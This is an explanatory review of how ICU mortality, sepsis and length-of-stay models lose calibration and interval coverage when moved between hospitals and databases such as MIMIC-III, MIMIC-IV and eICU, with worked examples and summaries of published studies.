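# Clinical risk prediction across hospitals and intensive care databases: calibration and prediction intervals under distribution shift

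## What do calibration, prediction intervals and distribution shift mean in intensive care?

Clinical risk prediction uses a patient's recorded data to estimate how likely an outcome is or how large a quantity will be. A risk model is the rule that turns the data into the estimate. Intensive care units (ICUs) suit such models because staff record vital signs, laboratory results and treatments around the clock, and because death is common there. In MIMIC-III, a public database from one Boston hospital, 11.5 percent of adult admissions ended in death before discharge (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*).

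Researchers often build a model on patients from one hospital or database, the source, and then apply it to patients from another, the target. At the target, the predicted risks may no longer match the rates at which patients die, and a range around a prediction may contain the true outcome less often than its stated percentage.

### What the models predict, and from what

Death is by far the most common target. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, Lamer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,307 studies that used open ICU databases up to August 2022. Mortality was an outcome in 878 of them and length of stay in 27.

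A typical mortality model uses data from the patient's first 24 hours in the unit. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes APACHE IV, a severity score for comparing the performance of ICUs, as a logistic regression on physiological measurements, chronic illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) uses only the day's worst reading for each of 12 vital signs and laboratory values, plus age and whether the patient came in for elective surgery. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) keeps 183 variables in one of its datasets and tries logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. All these models need a full day of data, so none can make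 a prediction at admission.

Sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, is a harder target because researchers have to compute the outcome itself from the record. The current definition, Sepsis-3, combines signs of infection with a rise in an organ-failure score, and research groups translate it into code in different ways. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2023), in *ricu*, found published figures for the share of MIMIC-III patients with sepsis ranging from 11.3 to 49.1 percent. Some of that spread comes from which patients each study included, but Bennett and colleagues argue that differences in the code must explain a significant part. To interpret a predicted sepsis risk of 20 percent, a reader therefore needs to know how the model's developers defined sepsis.

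Remaining length of stay is a number of days. Most stays are short, but a few are very long. In MIMIC-III, the median ICU stay was 2.1 days, and a quarter of stays lasted more than 4.6 days. A single predicted number summarizes such varied stays poorly, which is one reason to predict a range.

### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose 1,000 patients enter a unit. The true risk of death is 40 percent for 200 of them and 5 percent for the other 800. A model predicts exactly these risks. On average 120 patients will die, 80 from the smaller group and 40 from the larger. A second model halves every prediction, to 20 percent and 2.5 percent.

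The halving does not change how patients are ranked. Discrimination depends only on this ranking and is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The AUROC is the probability that a random patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a random patient who survived, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here the AUROC is 0.77 both before and after the halving.

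The altered model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks do not match observed rates. It predicts 60 deaths, but 120 occur. A hospital that reserved a treatment for patients with a predicted risk above 30 percent would now give it to nobody.

Analysts often check calibration with a plot of observed death rates against predicted risks. To put numbers on it they fit a second, very small regression at the hospital in question:

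logit P(outcome) = a + b × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The calibration intercept a is ideally 0 and the calibration slope b is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, for example, about 6 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 2 percent die, as do about 82 percent of those with a predicted risk of 90 percent. Singh and colleagues interpret a slope below 1 as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned chance patterns in its training data along with the real one.

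When the intercept a and slope b are fitted together, a is the estimated log-odds of death for patients whose predicted risk is 50 percent, since logit(0.5) is 0. Few ICU patients have a predicted risk near 50 percent, so analysts also estimate a with b fixed at 1. This estimate is called calibration-in-the-large, and it is positive when more patients die than the model predicted and negative when fewer do. For the halved model it is about 0.86, whereas fitting both gives an intercept of 1.14 and a slope of 1.11.

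The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, with y = 1 for death and 0 for survival:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. For a patient whose true risk is r and predicted risk is p, the expected contribution to the score is r(1 − r) + (r − p)². No model can remove the first term, because even a patient whose risk is known to be 40 percent will either die or survive. Prediction errors affect only the second term, where squaring makes small errors tiny. In the example, the correct model scores 0.086, the halved model about 0.095, and a model that assigns everyone the average risk of 12 percent scores 0.106. A good Brier score therefore does not prove that a model is calibrated. The halved model predicts only half the deaths, but it scores better than the average-risk model, which predicts the total exactly, because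 the average-risk model does not rank patients by risk.

Real models can also rank patients well but misjudge the level of risk, though less starkly. *The Global Open Source Severity of Illness Score (GOSSIS)* (Raffa, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared its own mortality model, GOSSIS-1, with an updated version of APACHE IV on American ICU patients. The AUROCs were 0.904 for GOSSIS-1 and 0.869 for the APACHE model, and most readers would call both good. But the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.992 for GOSSIS-1 and 0.770 for the APACHE model, which means that 77 patients died for every 100 deaths the APACHE model predicted. The comparison favors GOSSIS-1 somewhat, because its developers trained it on other admissions from the same database.

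Research has mostly focused on discrimination. Of the 594 prediction studies in the review by Kallout and colleagues, 436 reported an AUROC, and none of the seven kinds of performance measure the reviewers counted assesses the calibration of risks. A newer review from August 2026, *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, lists formal calibration results for only three of its ten studies.

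### Three intervals that people confuse

A prediction interval is a range for an outcome that will later be known. For example, a model might give a new patient a remaining stay of one to nine days, at a stated level of 90 percent. Two weeks later, anyone can check whether the stay fell within that range.

An interval for a patient's risk, such as "risk of death 18 percent, range 12 to 27 percent", looks similar on a screen, but nobody ever observes the risk itself. The record shows only whether the patient lived or died, so checking the range requires assumptions or large groups of similar patients.

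A prediction interval for a model's AUROC at a hospital that has not yet used it might run from 0.74 to 0.88. Estimating this interval requires results from many hospitals, however many patients each of them has. An ordinary confidence interval is easy to mistake for it. *GOSSIS-1-eICU* (Raffa, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.904 with a range of 0.900 to 0.909, which is narrow because the test set had 39,318 patients. That range describes the uncertainty of an average over patients like those in the database, and the AUROC at a particular hospital could fall well outside it.

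### Coverage, and what an interval looks like for a yes-or-no outcome

Coverage is the share of patients whose interval contains their true outcome. If X is a patient's data, Y the outcome and C(X) the interval, a coverage target of 90 percent means P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.9. An interval must also be narrow enough to be useful, since one from zero days to infinity would have perfect coverage.

Death in intensive care is a yes-or-no outcome, so the model gives a prediction set of labels instead of an interval. The set can contain "survives", "dies", both or neither. In the rule that You and colleagues use, each label gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the label fits the prediction. The score for "dies" is 1 minus the predicted risk of death, and the score for "survives" is the predicted risk. The set includes every label with a score at or below a threshold q.

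Conformal prediction sets the threshold q from the model's errors on held-out patients with known outcomes. If q is 0.6, a patient with a predicted risk of 10 percent gets {survives}, one at 80 percent gets {dies}, and one at 50 percent gets both labels, because neither scores above 0.6. If q were 0.3, the patient at 50 percent would get an empty set. A set with both labels always covers the outcome, but the doctor learns from it only that the model cannot rule out either label at this level. An empty set never covers the outcome, but You and colleagues leave such sets empty instead of adding a label.

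Marginal coverage is the average over all patients, and it can hide large differences between groups. Conditional coverage is the coverage within a stated group or for a given patient profile. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11.6 percent of ICU admissions in an earlier release of MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, ended in death in the hospital. A rule that gave every one of these admissions the set {survives} would have a marginal coverage of 88.4 percent, but its conditional coverage would be 100 percent among survivors and 0 among patients who died. You and colleagues treat coverage over all patients, within patient groups and within hospitals as three separate targets, and a method can reach one and miss the others.

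### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of patient data X and outcomes Y. This distribution factors either as P(X) × P(Y | X), the mix of patients and the risk for each kind of patient, or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), the outcome rate and the distribution of patient data for each outcome. The three standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

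Under covariate shift the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same recorded characteristics keep the same risk. For example, in MIMIC-III, hospital mortality was 4.6 percent among admissions that began in the cardiac surgery recovery unit and 14.5 percent among those that began in the medical ICU. A target hospital with a larger share of heart surgery patients would have lower overall mortality even if its patients had the same risk as similar patients in MIMIC-III.

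Label shift is a change in the outcome rate between source and target while patients with a given outcome look the same at both. Suppose that 10 percent of patients develop sepsis at the source and 20 percent at the target, but temperatures, blood pressures and lactate levels are distributed the same way at both among septic patients, and also among patients without sepsis. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis for a patient with any given readings are 2.25 times as high at the target as at the source, so a 30 percent risk becomes 49 percent.

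With concept shift, patients with the same recorded characteristics have different risks at the two hospitals, and the differences need not follow any pattern. For example, two hospitals may admit identical patients with end-stage heart failure, but one moves dying patients to a hospice while the other cares for them until death. Their first-day records match, but fewer patients die in hospital at the one that uses the hospice. Concept shift also occurs when the hospitals define sepsis differently or when their patients differ in severity in a way that no variable captures. Whether a shift counts as concept shift depends largely on which variables are recorded, so adding the right variable can turn it into covariate shift.

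Hospitals differ in several of these ways at once. Distinguishing the types is still useful, because a correction that is exact for one can fail completely for another.

### The databases

Two of the most used databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III holds 53,423 ICU stays of 38,597 adults from 2001 to 2012. The current version of MIMIC-IV, version 3.1, holds 94,458 ICU stays of 65,366 patients from 2008 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Many papers use version 2.2, which has 73,181 stays and ends in 2019. Because the two databases share a hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, training a model on one and testing it on the other does not test it at a new hospital. To protect privacy, the curators also shifted each patient's dates at random, so researchers can place a MIMIC-IV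 admission only within a three-year period, which allows only a coarse look at change over time.

The eICU Collaborative Research Database is the main public source of data from many hospitals. It holds 200,859 stays of 139,367 patients in 335 units at 208 US hospitals from 2014 and 2015. The data come from a Philips telehealth service through which remote staff monitor ICU patients. Pollard and colleagues drew a random sample of patients within each hospital, so large and small hospitals kept their relative sizes. The Boston hospital does not use the service, so eICU is an independent test for models built on MIMIC-III. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) warn in *eICU Collaborative Research Database* that if a unit lacked the software link for a type of data, the database has none of that data from the unit, even if nurses took the measurements.

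GOSSIS-1-eICU is a cleaned-up extract of eICU for mortality prediction, with one row for each of 131,051 patients from 204 hospitals. Raffa and colleagues kept only stays longer than six hours and excluded ICU readmissions, patients under 16, and patients without a recorded heart rate or outcome. The hospital comparison by You and colleagues uses the 82 hospitals in this release with at least 500 records. The European counterparts are HiRID, with almost 34,000 admissions to the university hospital in Bern from 2008 to 2016, and AmsterdamUMCdb, with 23,106 admissions to an academic center in the Netherlands from 2003 to 2016.

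Of the 1,307 studies in the review by Kallout and colleagues, 905 used MIMIC-III and only 196 used eICU. Most of the studies (1,186) relied on a single open database.

MIMIC, eICU and GOSSIS-1-eICU are all available through PhysioNet, an online repository for medical research data. Applicants must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) reported significant delays in handling applications in June 2026. PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* bars users from sharing the data, trying to identify any patient or institution, or using the data for anything but scientific research. It also requires those who publish openly to share their code. The hospitals in eICU are identified only by number, so a researcher who finds that a model fails at one of them cannot ask its staff what they do differently.

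## Why does a model's calibration change between hospitals?

Several unrelated differences between hospitals can worsen a risk model's calibration. Some move all risks up or down together, which affects calibration-in-the-large. Others change how far apart the predictions should be, which affects the calibration slope.

Overfitting pushes the calibration slope below 1 even for new patients at the source hospital. The average predicted risk there can still be right, because risks that are too low for healthier patients offset risks that are too high for sicker ones. Only a test on new patients reveals the problem. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for ICU patients with sepsis. Only 38 reported anything on calibration, and 27 tested a model on patients from elsewhere.

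### When only the outcome rate differs

Label shift is the one case with an exact and simple correction. Let π_S and π_T be the outcome rates at the source and the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds of death at the source for a patient with data x are

P_S(Y=1 | x) / P_S(Y=0 | x) = [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)] × [π_S / (1 − π_S)].

The first factor compares how common these readings are among patients who die and among patients who survive. Under label shift it is the same at both hospitals, so only the second factor changes. Dividing the target's equation by the source's gives

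target odds = source odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)].

If mortality is 12 percent at the source hospital and 6 percent at the target, the odds of death are 0.136 and 0.064, and the ratio of target to source odds is 0.468. A predicted risk of 30 percent has odds of 0.429. Multiplying these odds by 0.468 gives 0.201, a risk of about 17 percent. The same factor lowers a predicted risk of 80 percent to 65 percent, and 2 percent to just under 1 percent.

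Multiplying the odds by 0.468 subtracts 0.76 from every prediction on the logit scale. A model calibrated at the source will therefore have a calibration-in-the-large of −0.76 and a slope of exactly 1 at the target. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that the model's AUROC will not change. The AUROC depends only on how the predictions are distributed among patients who die and among those who survive, and label shift changes neither distribution.

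The derivation also works with the model's score in place of x, as in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The model's scores therefore have to be calibrated at the source, but the model need not be right about every kind of patient. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. If the calibration slope is 0.7 at the source, it will still be 0.7 after the correction.

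Van Amsterdam, like Flores and colleagues, uses the direction of causation to judge whether label shift describes a real difference between two ICUs. In diagnosis, the disease causes the readings. Sepsis causes fever and high lactate, and may do so in the same way everywhere, so a change in how common it is resembles label shift. In prognosis, the patient's condition comes first and death follows from it, so a hospital with half the mortality may simply have healthier patients. The model would then already predict about 6 percent on average from their better readings, and the label shift correction would wrongly lower that average to roughly 3 percent. An analyst cannot tell which case applies from the two mortality rates alone.

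Van Amsterdam checked part of this theory against 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The theory implies that AUROC should vary more between settings for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, and the variance of its relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data had no numerical measures of calibration, so the part of the theory about calibration, which matters most here, remains untested.

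### When the mix of patients differs

A correct model stays calibrated under pure covariate shift. Suppose the model's prediction equals the true risk for every patient profile at the source hospital. The target hospital has the same profiles in different proportions, and the risk of each profile is unchanged. The predictions therefore still equal the true risks, so the average error is zero whatever the proportions. Van Amsterdam's version of this proof also requires that every kind of patient at the target occurs at the source. The AUROC may still rise or fall, because patients are easier to rank when their risks are far apart.

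Being correct is a much stronger condition than being calibrated at the source, where errors in different groups can cancel. For example, a model might predict a 10 percent risk of death for two groups of patients with similar vital signs, one recovering from heart surgery with a true risk of 5 percent and one with medical illnesses and a true risk of 15 percent. If the source has equal numbers of each, 10 percent of them die and the model appears perfectly calibrated. At a target where four in five are medical patients, 13 percent die. The risk within each group is the same as before, but the errors no longer cancel, and calibration-in-the-large for these patients is now 0.30.

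APACHE IV, a standard ICU score, may be calibrated differently for different racial groups. Flores and colleagues examined its predictions in a public subset of eICU and found almost no loss from miscalibration among white patients but a large loss among African American patients, even though the AUROC was higher for African Americans. They don't generalize the result because the subset has too few deaths. If the result holds, the score's overall calibration at a hospital will depend on the share of its patients who belong to each group.

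The mix of patients can also turn an error in the slope into an error in the level. In a simulated example from *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), patients have a single characteristic x between −1 and 1. The true risk is 1 / (1 + e^−x), but the model predicts 1 / (1 + e^−5x), which is far too extreme. The calibration slope is 0.2 whatever the mix of patients. When patients center on x = 0, the overestimates and underestimates balance, and calibration-in-the-large is 0. When they center on x = 0.5, the model predicts about 92 percent for a typical patient whose risk is 62 percent, and calibration-in-the-large is nearly −2. An overfitted mortality model can likewise predict the right number of deaths at its original hospital and too many at a hospital with sicker patients.

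Differences in severity that nobody records also change calibration, and no better model built from the same data can avoid this. If the two groups in the example above differ in frailty, and neither hospital records frailty, then patients with identical records have a risk of 10 percent at one hospital and 13 percent at the other, a difference called concept shift. Unrecorded severity mainly changes calibration-in-the-large when it is spread evenly over all patients, but it also changes the calibration slope when it is concentrated among those who already look sick.

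### Treatment, and what counts as the outcome

Better treatment lowers the risk of death for patients with the same first-day readings. If it cuts every patient's odds of death by the same factor, only calibration-in-the-large changes, becoming negative. If it mainly helps the sickest patients, the high predictions become too high while the low ones stay about right, so the calibration slope falls too.

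*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which researchers tried to explain why a model had lost its calibration. One model of delirium in ICU patients overestimated the risk in a multinational study, possibly because of differences in admission policy and sedation. A model of heart and metabolic disease, built on data from 1989 to 2005, overestimated the risk in people followed from 2004 to 2012. Blood pressure drugs and statins had become more common by then, but the later study also defined cardiovascular disease differently, so the overestimate has at least two possible causes. Most of the explanations in the collection are plausible accounts that researchers gave afterwards, and few of the researchers could test them. Better care, healthier patients or a stricter definition of the outcome could each produce the same calibration-in-the-large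 of −0.76, so the cause can't be identified from that figure alone.

The effect of the outcome definition is easier to isolate, because analysts can score the same predictions for the same patients against several definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues did this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), using a widely used model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. They trained it on about 250,000 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals near Boston, with Sepsis-3 as the outcome, and then ran it silently on 198,494 later encounters there, so its scores could not influence care. Most of these later patients went home from the emergency department, and few were in intensive care.

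Dutta and colleagues used two sepsis definitions besides Sepsis-3. SEP-1 is the basis for hospital quality reporting in the US, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event for surveillance. In the results below, AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when more of a model's alerts are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between scores and observed rates.

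| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The calibration errors deserve little weight because the model's scores are not meant as probabilities. The case counts matter more, because a model perfectly calibrated for Sepsis-3 would predict about 5,800 cases here, two and a half times as many as SEP-1 finds.

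Multiplying the predicted odds by a constant would not fully correct the miscalibration, because the definitions differ in which patients they count as having sepsis as well as in how many. If the only difference were label shift, the AUROC would stay the same, but it ranges from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions. The model has its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its highest AUPRC on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on.

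### How staff measure and record

Two hospitals may measure the same variable differently. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated this for logistic regression. They changed only the measurements and kept the patients and their true risks the same, which separates the effect of measurement from the effect of differences between patients.

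Random measurement error changes the calibration slope. In a model with one predictor, measurements that were noisier at the target than at the source lowered the AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.66 and the slope to 0.38. The noise spreads out the predictions but not the patients' actual risks, and the result looks just like overfitting. When measurements were more precise at the target, the model ranked patients better than at the source, with the AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.75, but its probabilities were badly wrong, with a slope of 3.1.

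A constant offset, which might come from a new blood glucose monitor that its maker has set slightly higher, has a different effect. In the simulations, it moved calibration-in-the-large to between −0.08 and −0.22 and had little effect on the slope or the AUROC. All these figures come from a model with a single predictor. The effects were smaller when a model had a second predictor that both settings measured alike, and ICU models usually have dozens of predictors.

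Recording systems add differences unrelated to the patient or the instrument. In eICU, for example, a missing software link can remove a type of data for a whole unit. If a model replaces each missing value with a typical one, the sickest patients in that unit will look average, and more of them will die than it predicts. Sometimes a variable in one database has no usable counterpart in another. *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients* found that MIMIC-IV lacked some of its eICU variables, and tested its model only on important predictors that could be extracted from both.

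### Which tests staff order, and when

Doctors order tests because they are worried about something, so the presence of a test helps predict risk whatever its result. Suppose that staff at the source hospital measure lactate only in the fifth of patients who look worst. Of these patients 30 percent die, compared with 7.5 percent of the rest, for an overall mortality of 12 percent. Another hospital admits identical patients but measures lactate in everyone. A model that used only the presence of the test would give every patient there a risk of 30 percent, but only 12 percent would die, because having the test there doesn't indicate that a patient looked worse than the others.

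This makes missing values informative too. You et al. use a version of the eICU extract that leaves the gaps unfilled, and their conformal method takes account of which values are missing.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated the two kinds of information. He trained models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients. He tested them on 21,682 patients admitted to the same hospital from 2013 onward and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. All the patients had spent at least 48 hours in the ICU, and the models used data from those hours to predict death in the hospital. One model received mainly the latest value of each variable. The second added trajectories, which summarize how severe, variable and fast-changing the values were. The third added observation patterns, which describe how often and when staff took measurements. He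 left out ventilation for the transfer to eICU because he could not define ventilation episodes comparably there, and he excluded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, from every model.

Pike's main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. Adding trajectories reduced log loss by 0.014 both in the later patients from Boston and in eICU. Adding observation patterns as well reduced it by a further 0.006 in Boston but raised it by 0.001 in eICU (95 percent confidence interval −0.001 to 0.004). When Pike gave each hospital equal weight, the model with observation patterns was clearly worse than the one without them.

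Observation patterns can carry information outside Boston. When Pike trained models on eICU patients, the patterns helped both in held-out eICU hospitals and in the Boston data. They still helped in Boston when he cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the number of patients does not explain the difference. He suggests that training on many hospitals prevents a model from relying on the practices of one. The results fit that explanation, but eICU and MIMIC also differ in their patients and variable definitions, and Pike acknowledges that he cannot separate these influences.

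Another of Pike's experiments shows how much a model with observation patterns depends on when measurements are taken. He deleted about three quarters of each eICU patient's measurements and varied which ones he kept. Keeping measurements spread over the 48 hours, instead of a random selection of the same size, reduced log loss by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns and by 0.007 for the trajectory model. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements also did far more harm to the model with observation patterns than to the trajectory model. When he retrained the models on records thinned in the same way, observation patterns became useful again, so the problem was largely a mismatch between the training records and the records the models were used on. Staff do not skip measurements at random, so these effects may differ in size on a real ward.

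Pike cites two other studies from 2026 that support the same conclusion. Yamamoto, Wu and colleagues linked observation features in sepsis mortality models to a larger shift between the MIMIC-IV and eICU databases. Zou and colleagues found that adding such features to trajectories did little to improve predictions of acute kidney injury.

Pike also gives calibration figures for both targets, before any recalibration:

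| Target | Inputs | AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Latest values | 0.849 | 0.266 | 1.178 |
| MIMIC-IV | + trajectories | 0.870 | 0.539 | 1.276 |
| MIMIC-IV | + observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.467 | 1.250 |
| eICU | Latest values | 0.790 | −0.080 | 1.022 |
| eICU | + trajectories | 0.819 | 0.073 | 1.149 |
| eICU | + observation patterns | 0.818 | 0.018 | 1.106 |

Pike does not explain in the main text of his article how he estimated the intercepts, and their meaning depends on the method. The difference can be large. *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* reports both versions for a model of one-year mortality in MIMIC-IV. The intercept was 0.228 when fitted together with a slope of 0.287, but calibration-in-the-large was 1.398. A reader who mistook 0.228 for calibration-in-the-large would not realize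 that 79 percent more patients died than the model predicted.

Pike's intercepts were probably estimated jointly with the slopes. Within each target, the intercepts rise and fall with the slopes, as expected from a joint fit when most predicted risks are below 50 percent. If the trajectory model's intercept of 0.539 were a calibration-in-the-large, the model would have predicted far too few deaths among later patients at its own hospital. That seems unlikely, because their mortality of 13.7 percent was close to the 12.9 percent in the training data.

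The joint estimates for the trajectory model imply that, of patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent, about 9 percent died in MIMIC-IV and 8 percent in eICU. At a predicted risk of 50 percent, the figures were about 63 and 52 percent. All six calibration slopes are above 1, whereas overfitting produces slopes below 1. Two possible causes, neither of which Pike tests, are more precise measurements in the target databases, as in the simulations by Luijken and colleagues, and a training method that keeps predictions close to the average.

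Calibration was closer to ideal in eICU than at the home hospital, even though discrimination was worse. But the eICU figures pool 204 hospitals, so overestimated risks at some can cancel underestimated risks at others.

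## How much calibration is lost when a model moves to another hospital or database?

Testing a model at one hospital at a time prevents errors at different hospitals from cancelling out, as they can in a pooled result, and making the model look better than it is. In 2022, Singh and colleagues tested models this way at the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays. They trained a logistic regression for in-hospital death at each hospital and applied it to the other nine. They trained each model on 1,631 stays and tested it on 1,631 at each new hospital, so hospital size could not distort the comparison. They repeated the process on 100 random samples.

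At the new hospital, the median AUROC was 0.801 and the median calibration slope was 0.853, with half of the slopes between 0.725 and 0.983. If a model gives one patient ten times another's odds of death, a slope of 0.853 means that the real odds differ by a factor of 10^0.853, or about seven. At a slope of 0.725, the factor is about five. Singh and colleagues did not estimate the calibration intercept, so we can't tell from their results whether the models predicted too many deaths or too few.

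The move to another hospital probably explains only part of the shortfall in slope. The median drop from held-out patients at the home hospital was 0.074, so a typical slope at the home hospital was already around 0.93. Mortality was between 3.9 and 9.3 percent at most of the hospitals, so a training sample held roughly 60 to 140 deaths for 14 predictors, and some overfitting is likely with so few.

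The model from hospital 73, the largest in the database, did much worse than most. Its calibration slope fell by a median of 0.312 and its AUROC by 0.087. Mortality there was well below that at the other hospitals, so a sample of fixed size contained fewer deaths to learn from. Singh and colleagues also tested whether differences between two hospitals' data predicted the loss, and found only a low correlation.

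### Does training on several hospitals help?

Singh and colleagues then grouped the eICU hospitals into four US regions, trained a model on 5,000 stays from each region and tested it in the other three. The median slope rose to 0.968, with half of the results between 0.904 and 1.018, and the median AUROC was 0.804. Each model was trained on three times as many patients as before, and the test data were pooled, so errors at different hospitals could cancel. Both differences could have contributed to the higher slope, as could the variety of hospitals.

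Pooling had less effect on differences between racial groups. Singh and colleagues compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, with everyone else. The median gap in calibration slope was 0.159 in transfers between hospitals and 0.104 in transfers between regions. The gap in the false negative rate, which is the proportion of patients who died that the model had classed as low risk, shrank from 9.3 to 4.0 percentage points. These are absolute gaps, so chance alone pushes them above zero, especially when a group is small. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 patients in the minority group. The remaining gaps are therefore partly noise, but the data don't show how much.

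The best evidence for multi-hospital training comes from an older study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018). Johnson, Pollard and Naumann used 50,106 stays from the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 stays each. They trained one logistic regression with 82 inputs on half of the hospitals and tested it on each of the others. Cross-validation within the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854 and a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.998. Results at the new hospitals varied around these values. Cross-validation was somewhat optimistic, but Johnson and colleagues judged the difference too small to matter in practice.

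They also tested whether a hospital would do better with its own model. Even at hospital 73, a large unit and again their main test case, a model from many other hospitals ranked patients better than a local one. The local model had an AUROC of 0.614 after 200 patients and 0.796 after 2,400, whereas the model from other hospitals had 0.849 from the start. Two more hospitals showed a similar pattern.

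However, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 across the new hospitals, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43. A model can be almost perfectly calibrated on average across a group of hospitals and still be badly miscalibrated at several of them.

All of these hospitals were in the United States and used the same telehealth service. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, using four databases: MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID from Bern and AmsterdamUMCdb. They harmonized the variables across 311,400 stays and trained neural networks to predict death in the ICU, acute kidney injury and sepsis. The journal version appeared in *Critical Care Medicine* as *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (2024).

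Models trained on a single database usually ranked patients less accurately in other databases. The largest fall in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained on Amsterdam data and tested on eICU. When Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a model on three databases and tested it on the fourth, it was often about as good as the best single-database model, with exceptions for kidney injury. Pooling is useful because nobody knows beforehand which single database will suit a new hospital best.

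However, the pooled models frequently overestimated risk in the database left out of training, even after recalibration on held-out patients from the training databases. A model trained on several databases learns an average of their outcome rates, which need not match the rate in a new one. These rates differed a great deal. Kidney injury occurred in 41.7 percent of eligible stays in MIMIC-IV but 18.6 percent in Amsterdam, and ICU mortality was 5.5 percent in eICU but 15.8 percent in Amsterdam.

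Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training algorithms that reward a model for finding relationships common to all its sources. None was consistently better than ordinary training on the pooled data. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in the Bern database from 0.683 to 0.754, but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU.

### From MIMIC-IV to eICU

Recent studies more often train a model on MIMIC-IV, which covers a single hospital, and test it on eICU, which covers many. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) is one of the few to publish both numbers needed to judge calibration. The model is a neural network that represents a stay as a graph, with each measurement linking the patient to a vital sign or laboratory test. It predicts, 48 hours after ICU admission, whether the patient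 will die in the hospital. Uddin and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2016 and applied it to 54,696 stays at 205 eICU hospitals.

The network was trained on about equal numbers of deaths and survivals, so its uncorrected risk predictions were far too high. Uddin and colleagues corrected them by fitting the intercept and slope on held-out MIMIC-IV patients. Afterwards, the slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 in three sets of test patients from the Boston hospital, including patients from 2020 to 2022, and calibration-in-the-large was within 0.05 of zero. Several years of change at one hospital, including the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, did little harm to calibration.

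In eICU the network's slope fell to 0.72, while its calibration-in-the-large was only −0.08. It predicted nearly the right number of deaths overall but exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. On the same patients, a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, had a better slope of 0.84 but predicted too many deaths, with a calibration-in-the-large of −0.40. Correcting for that shift lowers a predicted risk of 20 percent to about 14 percent. The Brier score was 0.088 for both models, so it did not show this difference.

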